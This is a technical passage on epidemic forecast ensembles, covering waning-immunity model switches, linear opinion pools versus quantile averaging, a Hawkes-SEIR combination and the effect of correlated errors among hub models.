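Howerton and colleagues include such a switch in a simulation study. Their models describe an outbreak over 52 weeks in a population of 1,000, all susceptible at the start. In one version of the study, each model assumes with equal probability that immunity is permanent or that it lasts 26 weeks on average. No run can exceed 1,000 infections if immunity is permanent. When immunity wanes, the runs fall into two main groups. Either the virus dies out after the first wave, with 500 to 1,000 infections, or it persists and causes 1,500 to 2,000.

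The probability that the modeller gives to the switch has a direct effect on the forecast. If waning has probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{more than 1,000 infections}) = p \times P(\text{more than 1,000} \mid \text{waning})$$

With $p$ at 0.1, the forecast chance of more than 1,000 infections is at most 10%. An ordinary SIR ensemble implicitly sets $p$ to zero. Early case counts contain as little information about $p$ as about the rate of waning, so the modeller would do better to base $p$ on an immunologist's judgement.

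A few yes-or-no switches add little work. One switch would double the 54 sub-scenarios in the earlier SIkJα illustration to 108. Ten would make 1,024 structures, and the modeller would have to refit the parameters for each.

For someone with a single epidemic model, varying its settings is probably the easiest way to represent a known doubt about its structure, but this leaves out processes that nobody has thought of.

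### Combining separate models

Independent teams are more likely to disagree about things that a single modeller would never have thought to vary. Their forecasts then have to be combined, and there are two common ways to average them.

Averaging probabilities, also known as the linear opinion pool, takes a value such as 300 admissions, asks each model for the probability that the count will be at or below it, and averages the answers. Averaging quantiles, or Vincent averaging, takes a level such as 90%, asks each model for its 90% quantile, and averages those numbers. If $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution from model $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, then

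$$F_{\text{prob}}(x) = \sum_i w_i F_i(x), \qquad F_{\text{quant}}^{-1}(q) = \sum_i w_i F_i^{-1}(q)$$

Both give the same mean. The first has variance

$$\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of each forecast and $\bar\mu$ is the overall mean. The second sum is the disagreement between the models. Averaging quantiles never gives a larger variance than this, and for normal forecasts it leaves out the disagreement completely.

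The SIR and SEIR models from the last section show the difference between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. The number of people infected per 1,000 was 767, 797 and 822 in the SIR runs, and 921, 940 and 955 in the SEIR runs. Averaging probabilities keeps all six totals. Averaging quantiles takes the mean of the two models' lowest totals, of their middle totals and of their highest totals, which gives 844, about 869 and about 889. All three means lie in the gap between the models' ranges, where both models have zero probability.

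Averaging two models with different structures would be a mistake if one of the structures is right, but it would be sensible if the models were noisy estimates of the same thing. For example, if three teams measure one transmission rate from different samples, their disagreement is sampling error, and averaging should cancel it.

Howerton and colleagues tested both methods with four simulated models whose average transmission rates ranged from 1.2 to 1.8 per week. In the most relevant case, only two of the models assumed waning immunity. They generated 10,000 outcomes from ten possible truths, half of them with waning, and scored the combined forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which WIS approximates.

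For cumulative cases, averaging probabilities scored better than averaging quantiles for 84% of the outcomes. Averaging quantiles put a peak of probability between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, between the two groups that the models predicted. But the largest number of cases in one week comes in the first wave, before much immunity has waned, so the models disagreed mainly about the transmission rate. For this weekly maximum, averaging quantiles scored better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the four models' rates.

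The two methods gave similar forecasts of cumulative cases when every model contained the waning switch and when no model allowed for waning, though in the second case neither could forecast more than 1,000 cases. So the choice of method matters most when the models differ from one another in structure. The percentages measure how often each method won, not by how much, and they depend on the ten truths, all of which lay within the range of the models. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice.

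Keeping all the differences between models' forecasts can make a combined forecast too wide. If each model is well calibrated, averaging their probabilities gives an underconfident forecast unless their forecasts are identical. If the models are overconfident, as most FluSight models have been, the extra width can improve calibration.

A hub can also trim the highest and lowest probabilities at each value before averaging. When Howerton and colleagues added a fifth model with a transmission rate deliberately set far above the truth, trimming improved the averaged probabilities of peak cases for 69% of outcomes. In a real epidemic, however, the outlier could be the only model that includes waning immunity, and trimming would then remove the most useful forecast.

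### A Hawkes process and an SEIR model

Temfack and Wyse combined two models as data arrived. One was a stochastic SEIR model and the other a Hawkes process, which describes events that trigger further events. Its expected number of new cases is

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{S(t)}{N}\,R_t\sum_{d\ge1}\omega(1-\omega)^{d-1}\,y(t-d)$$

where $y$ is the number of past cases, $R_t$ is the reproduction number at time $t$ before the model allows for people who are already immune, and ω controls how quickly the influence of a case fades. This is the general form of SIkJα, with the same pattern of weights that the SIR model gives. The two models are therefore less different than their names suggest. The main differences are that the Hawkes process has no exposed stage and works directly from reported cases, while the SEIR model estimates hidden numbers of exposed and infectious people.

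The program averages the models' probabilities, weighting each model in proportion to the probability it had assigned to the latest count. Standard Bayesian model averaging would use the whole record, so small advantages would multiply. If one model gave each weekly count a probability 10% higher than another model did, it would have 117 times the weight after 50 weeks. The models' disagreement would then disappear from the forecast, even if both were wrong.

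These are the root-mean-square errors of the forecasts:

| Test | Hawkes | SEIR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, simulated by SEIR, smooth changes | 24.7 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| Cases, simulated by SEIR, sudden surge | 15.0 | 16.5 | 15.7 |
| Cases, simulated by Hawkes | 3.53 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Reproduction number, simulated by Hawkes | 0.048 | 0.220 | 0.127 |
| Influenza cases, Ireland, spring 2024 | 64 | 89 | 58 |
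| COVID-19 cases, Ireland, late 2020 | 172 | 160 | 166 |

(For influenza, the team used an SEIRS model, in which immunity wanes.)

The combination was best or tied for best in three of the five forecasts of cases and was never the worst. That is useful to a forecaster who doesn't know in advance which model to trust, although each row covers only one forecast period.

A model with the wrong structure can forecast cases well and still misestimate the reproduction number. In the two rows for epidemics simulated by the Hawkes process, the SEIR model forecast cases as accurately as the Hawkes model did, but its error in the reproduction number was more than four times as large. This error did little harm to the forecast because cases were declining steadily. An agency that wanted to know how close the epidemic was to growing again would have had a less accurate estimate from the SEIR model.

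### Errors that models share

Combining models cannot correct an error that all of them make. *A Bayesian Ensemble Approach for Epidemiological Projections* (Lindström, Tildesley and Webb, 2015) showed this with nine versions of a model of foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock. The versions differed in how easily farms infected each other and over what distances. One set kept these settings within 5% of the fitted values, and another kept them within 20%.

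The team then simulated ten outbreaks with both settings 10% below the fitted values. The 95% intervals from the wider set always contained the true average duration, but those from the narrower set missed it because the settings in all nine versions were too high. The method weighted the versions by their agreement with the data and with each other, but no weighting could move the ensemble far enough. Separate models can share errors too.

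In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) measured how similar the errors of separate models are, using COVID-19 case forecasts that teams submitted to the US hub between July 2020 and December 2022. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups, the average correlation within a group was 0.82, and many pairs were above 0.95.

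If $N$ unbiased models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

Adding models shrinks only the second part. The table gives the typical error of the average as a percentage of one model's error:

| Number of models | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.6$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 89% | 97% |
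| 5 | 45% | 82% | 96% |
| 28 | 19% | 78% | 95% |

With a correlation of 0.6, 28 models reduce the error about as much as 1.6 independent ones would, and going from 5 models to 28 gains very little. (Dudley and Eisenberg's own illustration divides the error by $N$ where it should divide by $\sqrt{N}$. For 28 independent models that are each 5% better than the baseline, they get 3% of the baseline's error. The correct figure is 18%.)

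Among the hub's 28 models, the median model's average error was 87% of the baseline's, and the best model's was 67%. The ensemble's was 66%, much better than a typical model's but barely better than the best one's. Combining models is still worthwhile because forecasters cannot know beforehand which one will be best.

Shared errors also make the spread between models understate the uncertainty. In the same simple case, the variance between the models' forecasts is on average $\sigma^2(1-r)$. At a correlation of 0.6, this is 40% of the variance of each model's error, because the shared part of the error moves all the forecasts together. The average of 28 models would have an error variance of 61% of $\sigma^2$. An interval based only on the disagreement between models would therefore be too narrow, even though the models came from different teams.

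The 0.60 correlation between the models' errors has causes other than similar equations. Dudley and Eisenberg cite the small number of methods in use and the reliance on the same case, hospital and death counts. Their error calculation also contributes, because they subtract the reported count from each forecast. If a state reports a backlog of old cases in one week, every model appears too low. More varied models would not remove that part of the correlation.

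Dudley and Eisenberg recommend that hubs reward models for what they add to the ensemble and combine similar models with each other first, so that a large group of near-copies does not outweigh a different approach. They require that even an unusual model beat a simple baseline, since a forecast can be independent of the others and still be bad. They also warn that correlations between models' errors change over time. Two models that err independently in quiet weeks may miss the same surge if neither has data on the new variant that causes it.
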